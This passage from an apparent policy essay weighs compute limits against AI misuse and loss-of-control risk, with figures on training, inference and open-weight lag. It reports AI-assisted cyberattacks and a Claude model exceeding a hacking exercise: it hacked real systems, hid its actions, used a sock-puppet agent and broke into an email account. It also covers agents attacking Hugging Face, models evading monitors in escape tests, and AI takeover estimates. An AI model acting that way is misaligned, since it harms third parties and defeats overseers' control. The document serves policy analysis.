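Supporters of a ceiling on training runs argue that it would restrict AI systems more than malicious people. They expect the ceiling to stop anyone from training a dangerous AI system, while people can misuse a commercial service or a downloaded model with few chips of their own. Carlsmith also regards the concentrated supply of chips as a significant source of leverage over frontier development.

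The third premise describes an AI system that already exists. Before someone trains it, the system cannot invent better methods or hijack a server. The two sides are therefore partly talking about different stages:

| Stage | Effect of a compute limit on a malicious person | Effect on an uncontrolled AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has trained the dangerous model | Delays the model for everyone, including this person | May prevent the system from existing |
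| A developer has the model and keeps it private | Little effect unless the person steals it or gets access | May restrict how many copies the developer runs |
| The model's parameters are public or stolen | Restricts use only if running the model needs scarce chips | Restricts the system only if it cannot find other machines |

The original argument is most plausible in the bottom row, and the opposite view in the top row. The two views lead to different policies. Someone worried mainly about a dangerous model that already exists would want to know who holds chips and who rents them, while someone trying to prevent such a model from being built would cap training and care much less about a criminal with a few dozen processors.

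The opposite view is also weak because it assumes that governments can set the ceiling below the level at which a model becomes dangerous. Nobody knows what that level is, and better algorithms will probably lower it. Carlsmith accepts that this could shorten the time a limit lasts, particularly between countries that don't trust each other, but still favours "building the brakes", which means preparing to slow down in case stronger evidence shows it is necessary. Some people admit that humanity might have to slow AI down to survive but reject any attempt to do so. Carlsmith replies that their position amounts to "then our plan is to die".

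### Sooner, likelier and worse

"Misuse comes first" could mean that serious misuse will happen sooner than loss of control, that it is more likely over some period, or that it would be worse. The first premise is only that it will happen sooner. A danger that arrives sooner can still be less likely over ten years, or do much less damage.

The answer also depends on what counts as serious, and a fair test has to apply the same standard to both dangers. If an extortion campaign against hospitals counts, then serious misuse has already happened. But an AI agent has also broken into another company's computers against its operators' wishes, which is about as serious. If "serious" means a catastrophe that kills millions of people, neither danger has caused one.

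### Cyberattacks with AI

Computer crime provides the best evidence that people already misuse AI systems. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health-care providers and emergency services. The agent helped the criminal break into networks, choose which data to take and decide how much money to demand. Some demands exceeded $500,000.

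Anthropic described a more automated campaign that November, in which it said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was carrying out defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting passwords that didn't work.

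Both accounts come from Anthropic, whose product the attackers used, and neither has a comparison group. They show that attackers found AI useful enough to build a campaign around, but not how many of the same organisations the attackers would have broken into without it. The cases also give little support to the second premise, because the attackers used Anthropic's service and needed no AI chips of their own.

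The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, found that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but that it was unclear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more. In one competition the report describes, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Defenders can use the same ability to repair their programs.

Attackers who want to avoid a company's safeguards can use open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. An ability that appears in a closed model can therefore reach people outside any company's supervision within about half a year.

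### Biological weapons

For biology there are controlled studies, and their results become less alarming as the tasks get closer to real laboratory work.

The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) has 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 per cent on questions in their own areas of expertise. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 per cent. The questions were designed to be hard to answer by searching the internet, so the result suggests that models had learned some of the practical knowledge that usually comes from experience.

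Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, and those who also had the model scored 63 per cent. Someone with a good plan would still have much to do to get a working weapon. But Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give dangerous help, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

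In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), the research organisation Active Site tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. It randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Over the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that together resembled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. In the language-model group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet-only group, a difference well within what chance would produce.

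The novices with language models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. Pooling the data, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The models could therefore have slightly hindered the novices or more than doubled their success rate. Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, too few to detect even a fairly large effect.

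This is the strongest of the three designs because it measured what people did in a laboratory. But it tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of December 2026. Its participants were also novices, and a model might help a trained biologist more.

More recent evidence is less detailed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reprints an October statement in which Amodei says Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of biological assistance. The company has also blocked what may have been attempts to use its models for biological weapons. The statement gives no numbers, and Amodei was defending Anthropic's record at the time, so it is weaker evidence than a published trial. However, blocking customers loses a company revenue, which suggests that Anthropic takes the danger seriously.

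Safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of Anthropic's report, describes an eleven-month gap in one of the classifiers meant to screen out misuse. Anthropic found the gap only later, and changed its earlier risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons as a result.

### AI systems that exceeded their instructions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working without supervision. The report predates the evidence from that summer's incidents.

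The best documented incident occurred when AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise, in which the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs (21 per cent), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

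In one run, the model posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, and a human maintainer obstructed it. According to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose account appears in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), the model then tried to hide what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and argued for accepting the code. The model also broke into the maintainer's email.

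The 21 per cent figure doesn't apply to ordinary use. AISI had asked the model to hack and had deliberately given it internet access, and the model lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases. More importantly, the model deceived and attacked people unconnected to the test without being told to.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, found in the company's own records, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

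These four cases are weaker evidence of misalignment than the AISI test, since a model that believes a network is simulated has less reason to hold back. Anthropic went further in a letter to Congress, blaming the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals. According to Mowshowitz, the company later retreated from that letter, and Amodei agreed it could have handled the matter better.

OpenAI had a larger incident in July, when hundreds of its agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to Benton (2026) in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. Benton thinks Anthropic has avoided anything so severe partly by luck. He also warns that AI agents smarter than any living person may exist within a couple of years.

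These incidents were closer to early failures of the kind that could lead to a loss of control. People could still switch the systems off, so none was a full loss of control. The 2025 cyberattacks, however, were full cases of misuse.

### How low the risk was in 2026

Anthropic rates both dangers in its *Risk Report* (2026). The August edition, which covers February to July, raised the rating for the risk posed by misaligned models in important settings from "very low" to "low". According to the blogger's summary, the revised rating for known chemical and biological weapons is also no higher than "low". These categories are too broad to show which danger is nearer, but they don't support the view that misuse is clearly nearer.

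In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's reasoning about misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

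That distinction matters for the first premise. If alignment had kept the risk low, the risk might stay low as models improved, but if the models' limited abilities kept it low, it will rise as those abilities grow, unless developers make better safeguards. Jurkovic and colleagues were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing from it.

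METR had much more access for its next review, including extensive private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers whether AI systems were speeding up AI research enough to be dangerous. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low. It also thought those models might already have passed the early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for this danger.

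AISI's latest results suggest that oversight is getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) uses tests of new models to track how easily a monitor could catch a model misbehaving. Many monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and can better control what their written reasoning reveals when asked to. When the researchers told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

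Some of these changes happened faster than Taylor and colleagues had expected. Their tests measure whether a model could avoid oversight, not whether it would choose to. These results and the AISI hacking test, in which a model hid its actions without being instructed to, make it harder to assume that serious loss of control is far off.

### Christiano's three-year warning

Christiano helped invent the standard method of training models from human feedback and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. In November 2026 he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives his definition of a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who tried to stop them would be about as powerless as one who tried to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably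 likely that many people would die during the takeover or soon afterwards.

He gave more precise estimates in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). He put the risk of a takeover in the next year closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly above 10 per cent if developers went ahead at full speed. Without a slowdown, he thought there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If a takeover would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence built at full speed would lead to a takeover more than 30 per cent of the time.

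According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at close to 50 per cent if AI companies take no active steps to reduce it. That would be about 21 per cent a year if the risk were the same each year.

These are one person's judgements, made as a private citizen rather than for OpenAI, and there are no past takeovers to check them against. But he has led safety work at OpenAI and in the US government, and may know more than most outside experts about how these systems are built. If he is roughly right, a takeover could come only a few years after 2025 or 2026, when Amodei expected large-scale misuse to become possible.

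### Which danger is nearer

The best general reason to expect misuse before loss of control is that fewer things have to go wrong. Once a capable model exists, misuse requires only a person who wants to do harm and can get access, and many people already want to do harm. Loss of control requires that the model have a goal its developers did not intend, and that people fail to notice or stop it.

Access is the main reason to expect the opposite. A company has its newest model before the public does, and that model can use its own abilities without stealing a copy. Outsiders must wait for the release and get past the model's safeguards, or wait for an open-weight model of similar ability. If AI becomes dangerous at some level of ability, a system inside the company will probably reach that level months before most malicious people can use one like it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* supports part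 of this argument, because it rates a catastrophe from misalignment as less likely to start with customers' use of Anthropic's models than with the company's own use.

This six-month delay makes little difference if models improve slowly. But if AI systems are rapidly improving their successors, a company could go from a manageable model to an unmanageable one in that time.

Theft could remove the delay, because a thief who copied a frontier model could misuse it at once. If the company started losing control of the model, it might also be afraid to slow down while the thief could keep going. Ana Maria Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that very unsophisticated intruders recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of the companies' work on algorithms. Christiano wants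 developers to stop improving their training algorithms until security is better, which he thinks could take six to twelve months.

The first premise is therefore well supported for the harm seen so far. Criminals and a state-backed group used AI in damaging attacks in 2025, and operators have not yet lost the ability to stop an AI system. The premise is much less certain for catastrophes. Controlled studies have not yet shown that AI lets novices make biological weapons, and it is no longer unusual for people who work on the problem to predict an AI takeover within three years. Catastrophic misuse may still come before a takeover, but perhaps by months rather than decades.

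### Why the nearer danger may not deserve priority

Even if catastrophic misuse does come first, it doesn't follow that governments should concentrate on it. One way to compare dangers is by expected loss, which is the chance that something happens multiplied by the harm it would do. The figures below are invented to show how the calculation works:

| | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| When it might happen | Within a year | In about three years |
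| Chance | 30% | 2% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Expected deaths | 30,000 | 20 million |
| Share of the risk that a compute limit removes | 20% | 1% |
| Expected deaths prevented | 6,000 | 200,000 |

In this example, misuse comes sooner and is fifteen times as likely, but the expected loss from losing control of AI is more than 600 times as large. Misuse would be the larger problem only if the chance of losing control were below 0.003 per cent.

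The last two rows show that the limit removes a share of the misuse risk twenty times as large as the share it removes of the loss-of-control risk, so it does restrict people much more than AI systems. But the small reduction in loss-of-control risk accounts for about 97 per cent of the expected lives saved. Someone could accept the first three premises and still conclude that loss of control is the main reason to limit compute.

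The result depends heavily on how bad the worst misuse would be. Suppose it is an engineered pandemic that has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would kill 500 million people. The expected loss from misuse is then 25 million deaths, more than from loss of control, and the same limit prevents 5 million of them. It is therefore more important for governments to know whether AI will help people cause a pandemic than to know which danger will come first.

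Some people distrust this method because nobody can measure the chance of an event that has never happened, and a huge imagined loss can outweigh almost any evidence. The objection is strongest when the chance is tiny. Someone who put the chance of loss of control at one in 100,000 would calculate an expected loss of 10,000 deaths, and would reasonably prioritise misuse. Christiano's figure of 10 per cent for the next year would give a stronger reason to prioritise loss of control than the table shows.

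There are practical reasons to deal with the nearer danger first. Governments can learn from actual attacks which defences work, and a serious attack might persuade voters and politicians to support stronger measures. But some precautions take so long that governments cannot wait for the nearer danger to pass before starting them. MIRI estimates that secure controls built into chips, for example, may take up to five years to develop. If loss of control is three years away, work on those controls has to begin now. They would probably come too late for misuse that is only a year away, whereas companies can tighten user screening within weeks.

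## How much computing power malicious users need

Limits on compute can protect against misuse only if malicious people need enough compute for the limits to affect them. How much they need depends on whether they train a model, fine-tune an existing one, run one they have downloaded, or use a company's service.

| Route | Example | Compute | Time on one H100 at 40 per cent use | What could limit it |
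|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train a general model | A leading open-weight model of 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 400 years | MIRI's ceiling, chip tracking, export controls |
| Train a specialised model | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | About 10²⁰ FLOP | 3 days | Only controls built into chips |
| Fine-tune | A 70-billion-parameter model, on 10 million tokens | About 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 3 hours | Only controls built into chips |
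| Run a downloaded model | The same model, writing a million tokens | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP | 6 minutes | Only controls built into chips |
| Use a service | A chatbot on a company's servers | None of the user's own | None | The company's safeguards and customer checks |

### Training and fine-tuning

Most proposals to limit compute target the training of general models. Epoch AI estimates that training the leading open-weight models released between mid-2025 and January 2026 took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand H100s would need four to six months for such a run. In a 2023 interview, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim guessed that fewer than 100 organisations worldwide, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than a thousand chips for a couple of months at a time. The number has probably grown since, but a lone offender could not afford such a training run,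 and few criminal groups could.

Some potentially dangerous models are much smaller. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that AlphaFold took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, and that specialised biology models like it could help people develop weapons. The revoked American executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models, which was a thousand times too high to cover a model like AlphaFold. For these models, compute is a smaller obstacle than suitable data and the expertise to use it.

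Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to Ansari. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be less than 3 × 10²² FLOP, under a third of what MIRI's draft treaty would allow for retraining an older model. Developers can also get abilities similar to a large model's with far less compute than it needed, by reusing parts of existing models or training a small model on the large one's answers.

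### Running a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters. Each token takes 2 × 70 billion, or 140 billion, FLOP. A million tokens, enough for several novels, take 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed can do that in roughly six minutes.

MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP applies only to training, so it would not affect this use. Even if the treaty counted inference towards the ceiling, the user could generate about 7 trillion tokens before reaching it, which would take one H100 nearly 80 years. The American limit on renting chips to Chinese companies is also far too high to affect such use, because the 760 H100s it allows in one data centre could generate almost 190 billion tokens a day with this model.

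The six-minute figure applies when the chip handles many requests together. With a single request, the chip has to read all the parameters from memory for every token, which takes longer than the calculations. At 8 bits per parameter, the model fills 70 of an H100's 80 gigabytes, and generating a million tokens would take about six hours.

The number of chips a user needs can also depend more on memory than on arithmetic. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token. It needs less than a third of the arithmetic of the 70-billion-parameter model, yet at 8 bits it fills nearly all the memory of three H100s. Astral Codex Ten puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so three would cost $120,000. Most lone offenders couldn't afford that, but they can rent the chips for a few hours or choose a smaller model.

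### What runs on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models of six to twelve months earlier. For example, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG scored 74 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025, close to the 75 per cent that OpenAI's o1 had scored seven months earlier. Developers of small models often tune them for well-known tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

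A more recent comparison gives a similar result. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model from February 2026 scores about the same on Epoch AI's general index of ability as Claude Opus 4.1, one of Anthropic's best models of August 2025. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size takes up 17.5 gigabytes and fits on a gaming graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory. This compression can make its answers slightly worse.

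*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimated the compute needed for fraud, disinformation, voice cloning and faked images. Puri took past cases, such as automated posting around the Brexit referendum, and divided each into the text, images or audio that an AI system would have to produce. Puri then measured the compute for each item on a V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and varied the assumptions to get a range. One V100 or an Apple desktop computer could supply the compute in most of the estimates. Ten V100s, which cost a few thousand dollars second-hand and have roughly the same theoretical speed as one H100, could supply more than the highest estimates required.

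Puri also measured the compute used for ordinary work, including protein research, transcribing calls and recognising objects for self-driving cars. Each needed more than any of the harmful campaigns. A government that lowered its compute thresholds far enough to stop the fraudsters would stop the researchers and call centres first.

The study assumes that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters are good enough for these campaigns, which nobody has fully shown. It also doesn't cover biological weapons or the most demanding cyberattacks, which may well require a much better model.

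### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues explain how abilities spread as training gets cheaper. They write the performance *p* of a model as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

where *i* is the money a developer spends on compute, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance. Cheaper chips improve *f*ₕ and better methods improve *f*ₐ. Either improvement has two effects. The access effect is that a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers with the largest budgets reach new abilities first.

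Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost of reproducing that ability falls tenfold every two years. A company with $10 million could train a model with that ability after four years, and a person with $10,000 could do so after ten. By then, the original developer could train a far more capable model for $1 billion.

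By this calculation, governments would have ten years to prepare for lone offenders, assuming that people can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption because people can also use a company's service, download published parameters or steal private ones. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, the person with $10,000 doesn't have to wait for training to get cheaper.

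A limit that makes chips more expensive would weaken both effects. A ceiling on training would instead hold back the leading developers while smaller ones keep catching up. Pilz and colleagues expect the same convergence wherever performance reaches a natural maximum. Companies with the best models can use them to find and fix security flaws before criminals with weaker models exploit them, so a ceiling would reduce the defenders' lead as well as prevent some dangerous models.

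Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the leaders' advantage will eventually shrink even without a ceiling. They use a standard formula for a model's error *L* in predicting text after training with *C* FLOP:

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

Training can't reduce a model's loss below 1.7. Each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the loss above that floor, so the same relative advantage in compute matters less as developers scale up. A developer using 10²² FLOP achieves a loss about 0.43 lower than one using 10²⁰, while a developer using 10²⁶ achieves a loss only 0.10 lower than one using 10²⁴.

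The formula describes models that learn from a fixed body of human text. Gundlach and colleagues are less sure about models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate, since the leaders may then learn skills that aren't in the text. A small advantage can also decide a contest between opponents, such as an attacker and a defender.

### How far open-weight models lag

Testers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing an open-weight model's release date with that of the closed model it matches. Epoch AI does this with its general index. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, combines tests of software, science, mathematics and hacking. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI result. AISI's *How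 Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* cover hacking alone.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best released from January to May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| Digital Watch, reporting CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
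| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | About 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 months on short tasks, nearly 7 on simulated networks |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The choice of benchmark explains some of the differences. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on the private ones. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, so private benchmarks are probably a better guide to how useful a model is.

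The lag could also grow after a sudden advance. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, in two closed models, and warned that its figures don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat them. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The American models gained the most serious kind of control over their target in an average of 20 of 41 exercises, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

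But Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one attempt out of ten, while a month earlier GLM-5.2 had averaged only 11 steps. By late October, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to write working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each. An open-weight model can therefore be well behind the leading models and still endanger people who are slow to update their software.

### Lone offenders, criminal groups and states

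Hendrycks and colleagues put terrorists and small pariah states in one category, "rogue actors", but their needs for compute are very different.

A lone offender can do almost everything with a gaming graphics card, a few rented chips or a chatbot subscription. None of the main compute limits would affect this person directly. If chips became ten times as expensive, the offender might not be able to afford the graphics card but could still use a chatbot subscription.

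Criminal groups have more money and may want to attack many targets, which makes their use of compute easier to notice. In its simulated network attack, AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens. With the 70-billion-parameter model, an attempt that used all of them would take one H100 almost ten hours. Ten thousand such attempts would take a month on 135 H100s, or more than eight months on 16 H100s, the most computing power that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unregistered.

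However, the group could pay somebody else to run the model. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for two slightly older Claude models. Ten thousand attempts of that length with the open-weight models would cost between $12,000 and $460,000. A limit on owning chips would do little to stop this unless the companies that run open-weight models for others also had to check their customers.

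Among malicious actors, compute limits affect states most. A government with 2,000 smuggled H100s could train a model like the leading open-weight ones of 2025 in about ten weeks, but it could download one instead. Training a model better than those freely available would take far more computing power, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run would take the same chips about four years. Export controls and chip tracking can therefore keep a poor or isolated state from building its own frontier model.

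### How limits could still reach people without chips

Someone who runs a model on a gaming card depends on a developer that trained it on thousands of better chips. Limiting the developer could therefore deprive malicious users of future models without anyone having to find them. This is the best argument that compute limits would restrict malicious people.

All the leading open-weight models for which Epoch AI gives figures between mid-2025 and January 2026 took at least four times the compute that MIRI's ceiling would allow. If the ceiling had been in force, nobody could have legally trained them with that much compute.

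A ceiling imposed now could still delay the release of new abilities. Suppose a closed model would gain a dangerous ability in January, and an open-weight model would gain it that July. If a ceiling delays both developers by a year, criminals can't download a model with that ability until July of the following year. The ceiling causes this delay only if it applies to the developers that publish their models, and most of those developers are Chinese. An American ceiling alone would slow companies that already screen their users, but it wouldn't restrict DeepSeek or Moonshot.

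Plan A would go further and ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten, though it wouldn't try to remove existing ones. Companies would instead have to publish their research methods, so that others with enough compute could build comparable models. A company or government that followed the rules could afford to do this, but a lone offender couldn't. The ban might not change much if training costs keep rising. Recent open-weight models cost more than $100 million to train, and a company that had spent $10 billion on a model might not give it away even without a ban.

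Limits could also make large operations more expensive, but falling prices would soon offset a modest increase. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on leading benchmarks has fallen by a factor of five to ten a year, partly because of better hardware and methods. If that continued, a limit that doubled the cost of running models would delay a criminal group by about four or five months. A lasting limit on chips would also slow the fall in prices, so the delay could be longer.

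Finally, the high cost of training keeps the number of capable developers small. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous abilities to appear first at the largest developers, and argue that supervising those developers can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. Inspectors can visit thirty companies much more easily than three thousand. With fewer developers, there are also fewer places to steal a dangerous model from.

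### Safeguards and customer checks

Companies that keep their models' parameters private can stop misuse more precisely than a compute limit can. They can train a model to refuse harmful requests, screen conversations with separate classifiers, ban customers and withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous. Unlike a cut in the supply of chips, these measures have little effect on legitimate users. They are a much better defence than a compute limit against people who misuse commercial services.

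AI companies' safeguards still depend on people making the right decisions. Astral Codex Ten recounts that OpenAI banned a user over posts about gun violence months before that person killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the threat was not credible or imminent enough. OpenAI had noticed the danger, which nobody could have done if the person had run a model on their own computer.

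Publishing a model's parameters permanently removes most of these protections. The developer can no longer watch what users do or take the model back, and users can often undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Some recent open-weight models don't refuse much to begin with. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 turned down most openly malicious hacking requests but never refused to develop an attack when the request had no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

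Cloud companies could check the customers who rent chips to run such models. A provider can cut off a renter immediately, while a government can't easily recover a chip it has allowed someone to buy. Heim noted, however, that providers mostly know only how many chips a customer uses and for how many hours. That is enough to spot a large training run, but not to distinguish a small fraud operation from the thousands of honest businesses with similar usage.

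*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, which means running a trained model. Fifteen use technology that large providers already sell or operate. They work reasonably well if the provider cooperates and the user has limited skills, but none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Checking identities is harder for inference than for training, because providers receive huge numbers of small, often automated requests. The training thresholds that Ansari compares, including those in the EU AI Act, place no duties on inference.

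American policy has so far focused on closed models. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of some of them, but it reportedly doesn't cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Strict checks on closed models can also exclude people who need them for defence. ORF Middle East reports that only a few hundred approved organisations can use the American models best at hacking, and argues that nobody can predict which organisations attackers will target next. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems in July.

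## How much computing power an uncontrolled AI system needs

Most limits on computing power would not affect a scammer with a gaming graphics card. The argument's third premise is that they would restrict an uncontrolled AI system even less, because it could find better methods or take over other people's computers. This is plausible for a system that already exists and stays small, but wrong for one that nobody has trained yet, and doubtful for one that has to run thousands of copies or build its own successor.

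Suppose a model uses 10¹² parameters for each token, so each token takes 2 × 10¹² FLOP. These figures are illustrative, because leading developers rarely publish theirs.

### Before anyone has trained it

A common rule of thumb is to train a model on about 20 tokens for every parameter. Training the example model this way would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than a hundred times MIRI's ceiling. The run would last five weeks on 100,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilization.

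At this stage only people can evade a training cap, by training in secret or by finding methods that need less compute. The human brain gives a rough idea of how little compute better methods could need. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite estimates of the brain's capacity from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. At those rates, a brain would perform between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²⁵ operations in its first twenty years.

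The comparison is loose, since a brain's operations are not floating-point operations and evolution had already shaped the brain. But MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is within the range, so a method as efficient as the brain might produce a dangerous system without exceeding the limit. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that controlling compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

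### Running thousands of copies

A copy of the example model needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to write 50 tokens a second, or more than 2,000 words a minute. An H100 at 40 per cent use supplies enough for four copies, so 10,000 copies need 2,500 chips.

The 100,000 H100s that trained the model could run 400,000 copies of it as soon as training ended. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a similar surplus of computing power, which they call a hardware overhang. They thought chips might improve faster than AI software, so there would be enough cheap hardware to run thousands or millions of AGIs once somebody worked out how to build one.

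Memory limits raise the number of chips needed, as they do for smaller models. At 8 bits per parameter, the example model takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so one copy needs 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. Sixteen chips could do the arithmetic for 64 copies, but they would have only about 4 gigabytes per copy left for working data. If long tasks required 20 gigabytes per copy, only 14 copies would fit, and 10,000 copies would need about 11,400 chips in groups of 16. Larger groups would waste less memory, because more copies could share one set of parameters. A model that stored more parameters than it used for each token, as Qwen3-235B does, would need more chips.

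The table below leaves out the memory each copy needs for its work. It assumes each H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the price used in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a study of how well AI systems plan research.

| H100s | What the number refers to | Copies of the example model | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | The largest cluster MIRI's treaty would leave unregistered | 64 | $960 |
| 760 | The American limit on renting to Chinese companies in one data centre | About 3,000 | $46,000 |
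| 2,500 | The example | 10,000 | $150,000 |
| 15,000 | The chips Plan A's inspectors might miss out of every million | 60,000 | $900,000 |
| 1.7 million | OpenAI's estimated use in December 2025 | 6.8 million | $102 million |

These figures count against the third premise. A lone offender can work with one graphics card, but the example model wouldn't fit on a dozen H100s. Rules about clusters of chips would therefore restrict a large uncontrolled system more than a lone offender. The premise is more plausible for small operations, since 64 copies could run on a cluster that nobody had to register, and a smaller model would need fewer chips.

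### Renting chips, stealing them or staying put

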